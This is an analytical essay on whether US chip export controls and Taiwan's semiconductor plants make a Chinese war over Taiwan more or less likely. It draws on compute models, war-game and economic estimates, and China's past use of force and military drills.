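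Taiwan will still have most of the advanced chipmaking capacity. The economist Lien Hsien-ming expects less than 15% of TSMC's most advanced production to be in the United States by 2029, according to IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC’s advanced chips to US expected* (2026). TrendForce's *TSMC Expands US Investment to US$165 Billion* (2025) forecast that the United States would have 22% of the world's advanced foundry capacity by 2030. Both forecasts predate TSMC's latest $100 billion US investment, but its chairman, C.C. Wei, told investors in July that the schedule for spending that money would depend on the market. He also said TSMC was building 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan.

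Trump administration officials have demanded a much faster shift, with 40% of chip manufacturing in the United States by 2028. The Stimson Center expects American chip designers to rely on Taiwan for most of their best products long after 2028. Before the July expansion, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips* reported that Wei aimed to have about 30% of TSMC's 2 nm and newer capacity in Arizona once the plants were complete.

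The United States may be less vulnerable than these percentages make it look. Epoch AI found that the largest AI chip designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic dies in 2025. In an emergency, the US government could tell TSMC's Arizona plants to make AI chips before phone processors. Even 15% of TSMC's most advanced capacity might then cover a large part of what American AI companies need, although AI's share of demand has probably risen since 2025. The companies would still need memory from South Korea and somewhere to package the chips. China's ability to cut off their chip supply by using force against Taiwan may therefore start to shrink when the packaging plants open in 2028 or 2029, well before Arizona can match Taiwan.

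If war came before then, rebuilding would be slow. Wei told investors that it takes more than five years to develop a new technology and product, prepare the capacity and reach high-volume production. Expanding existing sites would be faster. TSMC's second Arizona plant needs about two years to go from a finished building to volume production. In a crisis, TSMC and its suppliers might shorten that if Taiwanese engineers could leave Taiwan to help.

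### A worked example of denial

This example uses illustrative round numbers. The United States starts with 12 units of installed compute and China with 1, the same ratio as in Rhodium Group's forecast for 2027 under strict American rules. The United States adds 12 units a year in peacetime. A war over Taiwan cuts those additions by 80%, to 2.4 units a year.

| Year | US, no war | US, after denial | China, doubling each year | China, adding 1 a year |
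|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 24 | 14.4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 36 | 16.8 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 48 | 19.2 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 60 | 21.6 | 16 | 5 |
| 5 | 72 | 24 | 32 | 6 |

If China's stock doubles every year, it passes the United States in the fifth year, with 32 units against 24. If China adds only 1 unit a year, it has 6 by then, and the United States still has four times as many.

If China doubled its stock every year, it would overtake the United States in the seventh year even without a war, with 128 units against 96. Denial would bring that forward by only two years. It would help China much more if American additions kept growing in peacetime. If both countries doubled their stocks every year, China would stay at a twelfth of the American total and could catch up only by slowing the United States.

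Doubling every year for five years means a 32-fold increase, which would be very hard during or just after a war. Foreign toolmakers would probably stop supplying Chinese chip plants, and the United States could attack or sabotage the plants, so even adding 1 unit a year could be optimistic.

Denial also works slowly, because it reduces the supply of new chips but leaves installed ones running. Two years into the example, the United States still has more than four times China's compute, even if China's stock doubles each year. If AI able to replace the best human researchers arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, American companies could develop it on chips they already have. A leader who believed that forecast would gain little by stopping TSMC. Denial makes more sense for a leader who expects the contest to last into the 2030s. That leader has less reason to hurry, although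 the plants opening in Arizona are still a reason to act sooner.

Installed chips eventually fail or become too expensive to run. If the United States lost a fifth of its stock each year, the 2.4 new units it added each year would only replace the losses, and its total would stay at 12. If China could still double its stock each year, it would pass the United States in the fourth year.

In this example, export controls determine whether denial narrows China's gap with the United States. Suppose Washington let China buy 3 of the 12 new units each year, on top of the 1 unit it makes for itself. After five years of peace, the United States would have 57 units and China 21, a gap of 2.7 to one. Denial would leave the United States with 24 and China with 6, a gap of four to one, so China would end up further behind than if it had kept the peace. Without those sales, five years of peace would leave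 a gap of twelve to one, and denial would narrow it to four to one.

In this example, the controls turn denial from a relative loss for China into a relative gain. This is the clearest way they could add to a motive for war, but it assumes that Beijing would buy the chips if Washington allowed it, and Beijing's delays over the H200 make that doubtful.

### What a war would cost China

A war that narrowed the computing gap would also do enormous damage to the world economy, including China's. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would reduce world output by about 10%, or roughly $10 trillion. It put the loss at 16.7% of GDP for China and 6.7% for the United States. China would lose more because it would be cut off from trade with its main partners as well as from advanced chips.

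These figures imply that the war would also weaken China relative to the United States. If China's economy was 65% the size of America's before the war, it would be 58% afterwards. China would lose years of progress in catching up economically in order to slow the United States in one technology. The estimate depends heavily on which sanctions other countries would impose and for how long, and it is nearly three years old.

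Force against Taiwan would also hurt Chinese chipmakers, which could lose foreign machines, spare parts and the engineers who service equipment already in their plants. Chinese AI companies would lose licensed chips, and probably most smuggled chips and rented compute. Washington would not relax its controls for years.

China might also lose the war. In 2023 CSIS published a war game that simulated a Chinese invasion in 2026. In most of the 24 runs, Taiwan, the United States and Japan defeated the landing, though with heavy losses on all sides. China's forces have grown since then, and the results of war games depend on their assumptions. But Xi would have to consider that a failed invasion might leave Taiwan permanently out of reach and threaten the Communist Party's hold on power.

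Defeat could also make nuclear war more likely. In a later war game by CSIS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when China's invasion was close to failing. Cutting off the United States' chip supply would not compensate China for a nuclear exchange, and the United States would have strong reasons to rebuild that supply whatever the cost.

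A blockade would be cheaper than an invasion, and Beijing could call it off. Bloomberg Economics estimated that a blockade would cost China 8.9% of GDP in the first year and the United States 3.3%. It would probably suit Beijing better than an invasion if the aim were to use chips as leverage. But the plants could restart once the blockade ended, so China would have to bear the cost for several years to come close to the effect in the worked example. The United States could also decide at any point to break the blockade by force.

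## Reasons for Beijing to wait

A war or a long blockade would do China great harm, but a leader might accept that harm if peace looked even worse. Peace looks better if China's position is going to improve anyway, or if China can get compute by less harmful means than war.

### Better chips from Chinese plants

China will almost certainly make far more AI chips in 2030 than it does today. Some Chinese scholars saw this prospect as a reason for confidence even before the controls of October 2022. McKinney and Harris (2024), in *Deterrence Gap*, a monograph for the US Army War College, quote a report that Fudan University in Shanghai completed in September 2022. It predicted that American pressure would "force" Chinese industry to develop its own core technologies, which would eventually make China harder to contain. Until then, the scholars expected China to be repairing the damage while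 the United States gained ground in AI. A government that believed this would try to avoid a fight until that period of weakness had passed.

The United States will improve too. On the worst of Rhodium Group's four paths, the computing gap is still growing in 2030 even though China makes more chips every year. McKinney and Harris also suspect that a government that can neither make nor buy the chips it needs may decide to take them. They call it naive to assume that China could never use captured plants. But they accept that China would first have to build its own network of suppliers around those plants, so it would still have to wait.

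The controls make waiting expensive, but much less expensive than war. McKinney and Harris cite a Barclays estimate that the 2022 controls would take at least 0.6 percentage points off China's annual growth. At that rate, China's economy would take about 30 years to fall 16.7% below where it would otherwise have been, the loss Bloomberg Economics expects from a war over Taiwan. Barclays made its estimate before the later controls and the recent progress in AI, so waiting may cost more than this.

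### The military balance

China's armed forces have been growing faster than those they would face in the Taiwan Strait, and the United States is about to retire some of its most useful weapons. The US Navy has four submarines that can each carry up to 154 Tomahawk cruise missiles, and it plans to retire all of them by 2028. According to McKinney and Harris, it will not replace that firepower until 2044.

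McKinney and Harris nevertheless expect the balance to start moving against China around 2030. The US Air Force wants about 100 B-21 stealth bombers in service by early in the next decade, and the analyst Robert Haddick thinks such a force could sink 300 Chinese ships in 72 hours. Japan and Taiwan are spending more on defence, and most of that spending will take effect at the end of this decade or later. China's economy is also growing more slowly than forecasters once assumed. McKinney and Harris conclude that "later is no longer better for China" and, with moderate confidence, put the chance of an invasion within ten years near the top of the 51% to 80% range. In a survey they cite, only 10% of specialists thought an invasion that likely.

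The forecast depends on the Pentagon receiving its bombers on time and on China adding less military capability than its rivals over the same years. Even if the forecast is right, American firepower keeps falling until 2028, so a Chinese commander would have reason to wait at least that long. Chips also play a small part in this window, because B-21s and Japanese defence budgets would worry Beijing just as much if Nvidia could sell to China without restriction.

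Export controls could still affect the balance by slowing the Chinese military's use of AI. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick 2026), an essay for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a study of thousands of Chinese military procurement documents. The armed forces want AI for drone swarms, finding targets and advising commanders, partly to make up for inexperienced officers. Many requests involve small sums and short deadlines, which suggests the military is trying out many ideas cheaply. Bresnick thinks stricter controls would hurt this effort but not stop it, because some uses, such as recognising objects in images, don't need advanced chips.

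### Licences, rented chips and theft

Chinese companies can also get compute without waiting for Huawei to catch up. Beijing can bargain for licences, as it has done since 2025. ByteDance and Alibaba train models on American chips in data centres outside China. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), the Institute for Progress had forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%.

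China could steal chip technology instead. In *The Chain of Peace*, an article for the online magazine War on the Rocks, Pham and Scholten (2026) give the example of Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company accused of using memory designs taken from Micron. Its Taiwanese partner, United Microelectronics, pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine, but a US court acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024. Stolen designs can save years of research, but China would still need machines that can make the chips. It could also try to slow the United States by sabotaging American data centres.

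Washington can take most of these remedies away. It has already restricted rented compute, and it could also refuse licences and pursue smugglers harder. If it blocked every remedy at once, Chinese leaders might conclude that they had no peaceful options left. Their ability to keep some remedies available depends on what they can threaten in return.

### Rare earths as leverage

Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which are used in the powerful magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply. It also produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips and military electronics.

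Beijing first used this position directly against American chip controls in December 2024, when it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States after the Biden administration widened the controls. In April 2025, during the tariff war with the Trump administration, it began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths. In October it announced controls on five more, along with some processing equipment and battery materials. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that, for the first time, China also claimed control over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. American chip rules apply to foreign factories in much the same way.

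Trump and Xi then agreed a truce at their summit in South Korea. Beijing suspended the October measures for a year and the ban on gallium and the other two metals until 27 November 2026. It kept the April 2025 licensing system, so it could still slow deliveries of the most important magnet metals during the truce.

China's October controls on mineral exports appear to have worked. The Straits Times credits them with helping to make Washington back down in the trade war, and Bresnick thinks they "spooked" the administration into seeking a détente over technology. Less than two months later, Trump announced the sale of H200s to China. Other factors also favoured that decision, including Nvidia's lobbying and the US government's 25% share of the proceeds. But China had won better access to American chips without using force.

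The American rule on remote access in November 2026 tested the truce. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule violated understandings between the two presidents. But Beijing extended its suspension of export restrictions on gallium until 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). It did so three days before the suspension was due to end on 27 November, though it could have retaliated just by letting it lapse. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) had reported, a week before the American rule appeared, that the pause on the October rare-earth controls would last until 10 January.

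Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, told reporters that China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted. "We do have many options," he added. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing had kept a "re-escalation switch" in case the next chip restrictions went further. For domestic reasons, Xi also wants stable relations with Washington before the Communist Party congress in 2027. These short extensions keep the threat of re-escalation alive from one summit to the next, and they suggest that Beijing thinks it has time.

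China's leverage over minerals did not stop Washington from issuing the November rule, although China may yet use it to weaken enforcement. It also gives the United States a reason to open mines and refineries, just as chip controls give China a reason to build chip plants. American progress is slow for now. Hindustan Times' *Trump faces China rare earth dependence as US mining projects lag* (2026) reported in November that delays in mining projects had left American industry dependent on Chinese minerals. If those projects succeed before China can make its own advanced chips, Beijing will lose its best peaceful remedy for the controls.

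### The silicon shield and its critics

China can use all these remedies whatever happens to Taiwan's plants. The theory of a silicon shield treats the plants themselves as another reason to wait. The journalist Craig Addison proposed it in 2000, and Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, popularised it in a 2021 article in *Foreign Affairs*. The theory holds that China would not want to endanger its own supply of chips, and that the United States and other countries might defend Taiwan to protect theirs.

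The online publication Domino Theory found that Taiwanese experts broadly agreed that the part of the argument about China's own chip supply was out of date. That part made more sense in 2000, when China needed Taiwanese help to build up its technology sector and TSMC was keen to expand on the mainland. China still bought about 36% of its imported chips from Taiwan at the time of Domino Theory's article, but the export controls had cut it off from many of the best ones.

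Others think chips were never going to decide whether China attacks. Chien-Huei Wu of Taiwan's Academia Sinica said that China would invade out of nationalism, not because of TSMC. Mark Liu of TSMC said that chips would neither cause an invasion nor prevent one. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?*, accepts that chips make an attack more damaging for China but expects China to attack anyway if Taiwan formally declares independence. That is a reasonable objection to the claim that chips make Taiwan safe, but it leaves open whether they might affect Beijing's decision in a less extreme situation, where it had more choice about when to act.

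Chips probably give the United States a stronger reason to defend Taiwan than they used to, since American AI companies now depend on Taiwan for their most important product. But the United States also has reasons unrelated to chips, such as its alliance with Japan and its credibility with other allies. Wu and others therefore doubt that TSMC's plants in Arizona will make much difference to whether the United States fights for Taiwan.

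### Suppliers that China can't replace

Pham and Scholten argue that TSMC's own dependence on foreign suppliers protects Taiwan, and they think the silicon shield theory should emphasize this. If TSMC could make advanced chips using only Taiwanese inputs, they argue, its plants would be a reason for China to invade, because it could seize them and run them. Some of TSMC's foreign suppliers rely on others in turn, as ASML does on German lasers and optics. They call this arrangement the "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together.

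This differs from the liberal argument about trade in general, because Pham and Scholten think what two countries trade matters more than how much. Trade did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022, and Russia sold its oil and gas elsewhere afterwards. A country that conquers one step of chip production still lacks the other steps, whereas conquering an oilfield is enough to get the oil.

*Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026) tests this on international crises. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, which records the conditions present in each case and looks for combinations that regularly accompany an outcome, here escalation. The study finds that complex international supply chains promote peace on the whole, and that bringing production home can unintentionally undermine it. A case study of chips and relations between Taipei, Beijing and Washington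 illustrates the mechanism.

The result supports the general idea, but it can't show how much protection Taiwan gets, because the method identifies patterns and does not measure how much a supply chain reduces the chance of war. Few past crises probably involved a product as hard to replace as an advanced chip, and nobody yet knows how the Taiwan case will end.

The argument also applies only if Beijing wants to capture Taiwan's chip plants. A leader who wanted to deny the United States Taiwan's chips would not mind if the plants stopped, and their dependence on so many suppliers would make them easier to stop. The testudo may still restrain that leader, because suppliers could also withhold the foreign machines and materials that China's own plants need. The strength of that threat depends on how much Washington and its allies still sell to China.

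### The risk after self-sufficiency

Export controls weaken this threat. McKinney and Harris point out that China loses less if war destroys TSMC when it already can't buy TSMC's best chips. Chinese plants could also replace more and more of the simpler ones. "Soon, nothing will be left to take away", they write. They would have preferred Washington to keep China dependent for as long as possible and save the threat of a cut-off for deterring a war.

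China is still some way from self-sufficiency in chips, since it continues to buy ordinary Taiwanese chips and gets most of its chipmaking tools from abroad. But as it learns to replace foreign inputs, it would have less to lose by fighting. The controls may therefore lower the risk of war now, because Beijing has a reason to wait for its own chips, and raise the risk once it has them.

In the earlier model of preventive war, where d = 0.9 and China has an even chance of winning, patience can lead to war. Suppose China values the present arrangement at 15% of full control over Taiwan, so that keeping it forever is worth 1.5.

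| Situation | Cost of war (c) | Value of war | What China prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China depends on foreign chips and tools | 4.5 | 0.5 | Peace |
| China has replaced some of them | 3.5 | 1.5 | Either |
| China is self-sufficient | 3 | 2.0 | War |

If China needs ten years to become self-sufficient, waiting until then to fight is worth about 1.67 today to its leader, compared with 1.5 for permanent peace and 0.5 for war now. During those ten years, this leader would look the same as one who did not intend to fight at all.

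The example probably exaggerates the danger. In it, self-sufficiency in chips reduces China's losses from war by a third, but in a real war China would also lose lives, export markets and imported energy, and the war might turn nuclear. If China had plenty of its own chips, it would also have no reason to fear losing the AI contest for lack of them, so only its older motives for taking Taiwan would remain.

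This later war would also be easier to prevent by bargaining than one that China started because it expected its chances to worsen. If the value of peace to China rose from 15% to 20% of the value of full control, China would no longer prefer to fight. Because China would be growing stronger, it would have less reason to fear that the other side would later break the deal. But an elected government in Taipei may have little to offer that Beijing wants.

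Pham and Scholten worry that if the United States made enough of its own chips, it would be less willing to fight for Taiwan, which would improve China's chance of winning. But American self-sufficiency would also make it less useful for China to deny the United States access to Taiwan's chips. Pham and Scholten accept TSMC's Arizona plants as a sensible hedge because those plants still rely on suppliers in allied countries, but they object to copying the entire supply chain inside the United States.

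McKinney and Harris also disagree with Pham and Scholten about when the danger is greatest. McKinney and Harris point to the middle and late 2020s, well before China can expect to be self-sufficient, because they think China's military advantage will fade. Pham and Scholten assume the risk is spread fairly evenly over the coming decades. They admit that analysts who see a high risk now and a low one later might reasonably prefer the technological lead that controls provide.

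### Would China have done it anyway?

There is good evidence that Beijing would have pursued self-sufficiency in chips even without the export controls, in which case the controls are not much to blame for it. Xi said in 2016 that dependence on others for core technology was China's biggest hidden problem. In 2019, the State Council set a target of meeting 80% of China's chip demand from domestic production by 2030. Matthew Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, writes in his chapter for the Hoover Institution that the subsidies China had set aside by 2017, together with those it was preparing in late 2022, came to about six times what Congress provided under the CHIPS Act.

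Bresnick makes the same argument about current policy. Beijing wants to buy the best foreign chips while it builds an industry to replace them. It has told data centre operators to get more than half their chips from Chinese companies, and chip plants to buy half their tools at home. Chinese officials know that Washington could cut off supplies at any time, so a pause in the controls would not persuade them to stop building that industry. Bresnick concludes that strict controls would do little to strengthen China's drive for self-sufficiency but would hold back its AI.

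This argument is convincing about what the government wants, but less so about how quickly it succeeds. In 2020, when Chinese companies could still buy most foreign chips freely, domestic production met only 16% of China's demand for chips, against a target of 40%. The controls then gave Huawei and Chinese toolmakers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia or American toolmakers, but they also denied Chinese chip plants the best machines. Nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without the controls, so it is hard to say whether they sped up or delayed self-sufficiency.

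Controls on chips and controls on chipmaking tools may affect Beijing's timing differently. Refusing to sell China finished chips creates demand for Chinese ones, but refusing to sell it the tools, or parts for them, limits how many it can make. According to Pottinger, China's main toolmakers still bought power supplies, vacuum systems and other components from American, Japanese and European companies in 2023. He wants to restrict those as well, and calls his policy "constrainment". Its aim is to keep China dependent on foreign technology, mainly so that China can't dominate the chip market as OPEC has dominated oil. He also hopes this dependence would make Xi less confident about weathering the economic shock of a war. But he doubts that Beijing yet fears the silicon shield, and he thinks chips are unlikely to be a main factor in any decision to invade.

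### Narrow controls or lasting denial

Pham and Scholten want to keep China dependent on foreign suppliers by making it less eager to replace them. Pottinger has the same goal but recommends the opposite approach, which is to make China less able to replace them.

| Proposal | AI chips | Chipmaking tools |
|---|---|---|
| Pham and Scholten | Restrict direct military uses, with expiry dates and conditions for removal | The same |
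| Pottinger, for the Hoover Institution | Mainly keep them out of advanced military and surveillance systems | Restrict widely, including tools for older chips and parts for Chinese-made tools |
| Bresnick | Restrict strictly and enforce better | Not part of his proposal |

Narrow controls on AI chips are hard to define. DeepSeek trains its models on American hardware, and Bresnick notes that those models appear repeatedly in Chinese military procurement documents. A chip sold to a civilian company can therefore help the armed forces even if they never receive it. Conditions for lifting the controls would also reassure Beijing only if it trusted Washington to honour them, and Pham and Scholten themselves complain that American policy is inconsistent.

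Strict denial needs the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to cooperate for many years, at a high cost to their companies. Pottinger admits export controls tend to delay a rival's progress more than they prevent it. If the policy worked, it would keep China from becoming self-sufficient. But combined with strict limits on chips and rented compute, it would also lead to the only forecast outcome in which the computing gap is still widening in 2030. Washington would then have reduced the danger of a war in the 2030s that would hurt China less, but given Beijing more reason to fear the years before then.

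Selling China a fair number of chips while withholding the tools to make them would address both dangers. Pottinger's proposal comes close to this, and Copeland suggested roughly the same policy in 2022. The main obstacle is Beijing's reluctance to accept H200s. Bresnick would object that the chips would help China's military in the meantime. He does not discuss in his essay how strict controls might affect the risk of a war over Taiwan, although he had warned in a co-written Lawfare article that such controls may have weakened the silicon shield.

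Whichever policy it chooses, Washington could withhold some supplies in peacetime and others only after an attack. The US and its allies still provide China with ordinary chips, materials, spare parts and engineers to service its machines. Pham and Scholten think the threat of cutting these off could deter a blockade as well as an invasion, as long as Beijing knows in advance which actions would trigger the cutoff and which would end it.

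## How China has acted when windows seemed to close

Chips can affect the timing of a war only if the few people who would order it consider chips when deciding when to act. China's leaders don't publish their reasoning, so outsiders have to infer it from when China has used force in the past and from what it has said and done since the export controls began in October 2022.

### Force when China was losing ground

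Most scholars of China's wars think the country fights when it is worried. Thomas Christensen of Columbia University made this case in *Windows and War*, a 2006 book chapter on how Beijing's reading of long-term trends has shaped its use of force. Brands and Beckley's essay *What Will Drive China to War?* draws on his work and concludes that China attacks when it thinks its enemies are closing in, rather than when it feels confident about the future. In the best-known example, the Korean War, China sent its army against a far stronger United States in late 1950, largely because Mao Zedong expected American troops near the Chinese border to be a lasting threat.

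In *Power Shifts and Escalation*, Fravel (2007) tested a narrower version of this idea on all 23 of China's territorial disputes since 1949. Fravel argues that a state's bargaining power depends on how much of the contested land it holds and how well its forces can fight across all of it. When that power falls, its leaders become more pessimistic about diplomacy and more willing to use force, either to seize land or to show that they will not give up their claim. The effect is strongest when the land matters a great deal and the state faces other threats at home or abroad.

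China used force in only six of the 23 territorial disputes, 16 times in all, and offered concessions in 17 of them. It seized less than 3% of the land it had contested.

| Date | Place | What had changed | What China did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Taiwan | More American fighter aircraft; talks on a US defence treaty | Shelled Jinmen (Kinmen), an island held by Taiwan |
| 1958 | Taiwan | More American arms, including planned nuclear-tipped missiles | Shelled Jinmen and Mazu |
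| 1969 | Soviet border | Soviet infantry divisions in the region doubled | Ambushed border guards on Zhenbao Island |
| 1974 | Paracel Islands | South Vietnam asserted its claim and evicted Chinese fishermen | Took the rest of the islands |
| 1988 | Spratly Islands | Three rivals had occupied 15 reefs and islets since 1980 | Occupied six |
| 1995–96 | Taiwan | Democracy increased support for independence, and Beijing thought Washington approved | Tested missiles near the island |

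In disputes over land borders, China used force against India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam, the neighbours best able to challenge it, but not against weaker ones such as Burma. In disputes over Taiwan and the smaller islands, it fought where it held little or none of the territory and so had the most to fear if its position weakened further.

Fravel found little evidence of opportunism. China did not become more aggressive towards Taiwan while the United States was fighting in Iraq after 2003, for instance. The American war with Iran in 2026 gave Beijing another chance to attack, but it did not. Admiral Sam Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, doubts that it was a good chance. *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing* (Altman, 2026) quotes him as saying that the most important weapons for defending Taiwan are anti-ship weapons, and that the war had used up few of them.

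Some cases fit Fravel's theory poorly. China assaulted Vietnamese hilltops in the early 1980s more because of its rivalry with Hanoi and Moscow than to gain the hilltops themselves. In 1958, Mao also wanted a crisis to rally the public behind the Great Leap Forward, his programme of rapid industrialisation, which explains why the shelling began that August.

### How far the record applies to chips

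Fravel and Christensen disagree about which kind of decline matters. Fravel looks at a state's position in a particular dispute, which he contrasts with Christensen's focus on China's overall position in the world. A growing American lead in AI would count as a decline in Christensen's sense, but in Fravel's only if it changed who was likely to win in the Taiwan Strait.

Fravel's list of the actions most likely to alarm a rival claimant includes sending more troops, building fortifications, developing new weapons for use in the area, and holding elections that strengthen one's own claim. American arms sales to Taiwan and Taiwanese presidential elections clearly fit this list. A chip shortage in Chinese data centres does not, although American drones or targeting systems that depended on better AI might.

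In the Taiwan crises, too, China aimed mainly to show resolve, not to conquer the island. It shelled small islands near its own coast in 1954 and 1958, and fired missiles into the sea in 1995 and 1996. This did not always work. In July 1954, Mao told colleagues that they had to "destroy the possibility" of a defence treaty between the United States and Taiwan, but the two signed one that December. Judging by this record, if chips alarmed Beijing in the same way, it would probably respond with missile tests or large exercises. Neither would capture TSMC's plants, and neither would disrupt their production much unless it grew into a long blockade.

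The record is also old. Fourteen of Fravel's 16 cases began before 1990, and the last two, the occupation of a reef in 1994 and the missile tests of 1995–96, involved no combat. Zhang (2019) found that China had mostly used non-military pressure in the South China Sea since 2007, even though its armed forces had become much stronger. China now has more to lose from fighting than it did under Mao, and it can punish its neighbours in other ways that would hurt it less.

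Researchers also can't tell from this record alone how likely China is to fight when its position weakens. They would have to count the times when its position weakened and it held back. Five times since 2000, Taiwan's voters have elected a president from the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which stresses the island's separate identity, and none of those elections led to a war. Fravel thinks crises in 1999 and 2002 passed partly because Washington reassured Beijing that it did not support Taiwanese presidents' efforts to change the island's international standing.

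### Drills and chip rules since 2022

If denying China chips were hastening a war, we should see some signs of it. China might hold large exercises soon after new controls, rush its military preparations, or stockpile goods that a war would cut off. Its leaders might also link chips to the timing of unification.

China has held large exercises around Taiwan every year since 2022. This table lists the main ones through 2025 alongside American chip policy.

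| Operation | Political occasion | Chip policy at the time |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Two months before the first controls |
| April 2023 | Taiwan's president met the US House speaker in California | Six months after the first controls |
| August 2023 | Taiwan's vice-president, Lai Ching-te, stopped in the United States | Ten months after the first controls |
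| May 2024 | Lai's inauguration as president | Seven months after the October 2023 rule |
| October 2024 | Lai's National Day speech | A year after the October 2023 rule |
| December 2024 (unannounced naval deployment) | Lai's stops in Hawaii and Guam | About a week after the December 2024 rule |
| April 2025 | Lai had called China a "foreign hostile force" | Over two months after the AI Diffusion Rule |
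| December 2025 | An American arms package worth about $11 billion | Three weeks after Trump allowed H200 sales |

Only the naval deployment of December 2024 closely followed a new control, and Taiwanese security officials said at the time that China had begun planning it in October, before the rule came out. One such match was also likely to occur by chance. Washington tightened its chip policy five times between October 2022 and the end of 2025, counting the halt to H20 sales, and the months immediately after those changes make up about 13% of the period. If the seven operations in that period had been timed at random, there would have been about a 62% chance of at least one occurring in such a month.

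The Justice Mission 2025 exercise is the clearest evidence against a link between chip controls and Chinese military pressure on Taiwan. It began on 29 December (Erickson 2025, *The Pentagon's New China Report*), after an American arms sale to Taiwan and while Washington was loosening its chip policy.

China's stated reason for a show of force is not always the real one. The military analyst James Siebens notes in China Focus' *Interview with James Siebens on Taiwan and China's Strategy* that China generally presents displays of force as responses to provocation, even though it increasingly uses them to improve its position. But if Beijing wanted to deter new chip controls, it would have good reason to name them, because a show of force can't change American chip policy if nobody in Washington knows it is about chips.

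The 2026 training season came late in the year, close to the November rule on rented compute. Paparo attributed the timing to the weather and a Communist Party plenum. He called it the largest Chinese training operation so far, followed by 2025's. But American officials told Reuters in October that they thought the 2025 exercises had been smaller and less threatening than those of the previous few years. Neither account connects the size of the exercises to chips.

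### What Chinese leaders connect with Taiwan

Chinese leaders talk about Taiwan as a matter of sovereignty. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Xi called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries and warned him of conflict if they mishandled it, according to *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (2026), which Sherry Hsiao wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations. After his return visit to Washington in late September, Xi spoke of developing relations across the strait peacefully to achieve "reunification". As reported, he did not mention chips in either statement.

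Beijing has mostly responded to chip controls with economic measures. It complained to the World Trade Organization, restricted mineral exports and bargained for licences. These responses suggest that it treats the controls as part of an economic dispute that it can win or settle.

Chen Wenling did connect the two subjects, in the remark Copeland cited in his 2022 essay. Chen was chief economist of the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, a think tank under the government's main economic planning agency. In a speech that a Chinese news site published in June 2022, she said China must recover Taiwan and seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions on China like those on Russia. She also complained that TSMC was moving production to the United States.

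The speech deserves some weight because it shows that someone fairly close to the government had thought of seizing TSMC and worried that the opportunity might pass. But Chen had no authority over the armed forces, and she spoke four months before the first controls. She called for the seizure if the United States imposed a near-total economic cut-off, which it has never done. Officials who agreed with her had an obvious occasion to repeat the threat when the controls came in October 2022, but they responded with a trade complaint instead.

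### Stockpiles

Chinese companies have stockpiled foreign chip parts, most visibly high-bandwidth memory. A company that expected export controls but not war would have done the same. Huawei has also been using up its stock to make chips. A government preparing for a blockade might have told the company to keep some in reserve.

The H200s waiting in Hong Kong are harder to reconcile with preparations for war. A government planning to fight in 2027 or 2028 should want as many of the chips as possible before war ended legal imports. Beijing might refuse them, however, if it feared hidden flaws that Washington could exploit in wartime. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about the security of its H20 chip in 2025.

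Other stockpiles are more ambiguous evidence. China's central bank resumed reporting gold purchases in November 2022, a month after the first chip controls, but the Western freeze on Russia's foreign reserves earlier that year explains the timing better. Gold held at home is useful to a government that fears sanctions because foreign governments can't freeze it. China also has large reserves of oil and grain, which it began building long before the chip controls.

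### The 2027 goal

Much of the alarm about an early attack comes from one date, 2027. In October 2020 the Communist Party set the armed forces a modernisation goal for that year, the centenary of their founding. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then the US commander in the Pacific, told Congress that China could threaten Taiwan within six years. In 2023 the CIA director, William Burns, said that Xi had instructed his forces to be ready by 2027 to invade successfully. China has never publicly confirmed such an order.

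The party set this goal two years before the first chip controls, so the controls did not cause it. They could have led Beijing to move the date up, but American officials still give it as 2027. *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that General Ronald Clark, who commands US Army forces in the Pacific, treats the date as a deadline for preparedness, not a forecast of war.

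China's forces are growing quickly. Paparo said that in 18 months they had added more than 30 warships, 200 modern fighters and 800 ballistic missiles. Taiwan's defence ministry emphasised China's preparations for a landing more in its 2026 report than in the previous one, according to an analyst in Focus Taiwan's *New report shows PLA prioritizing joint island-landing capabilities* (2026). The Pentagon concluded in its annual report of December 2025 that Beijing expects its forces to be able to win a war over the island before 2028, as Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) reported.

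This build-up would worry Taiwan whatever its cause, but it is weak evidence about the effect of chip controls. Paparo thinks Beijing will keep expanding its forces for as long as it can pay for them. He also thinks those forces were already prepared for a war China might feel compelled to fight, such as one over a Taiwanese declaration of independence, and have been working towards the ability to fight a war of choice. That ability would give Xi more freedom to decide when to act, or to wait.

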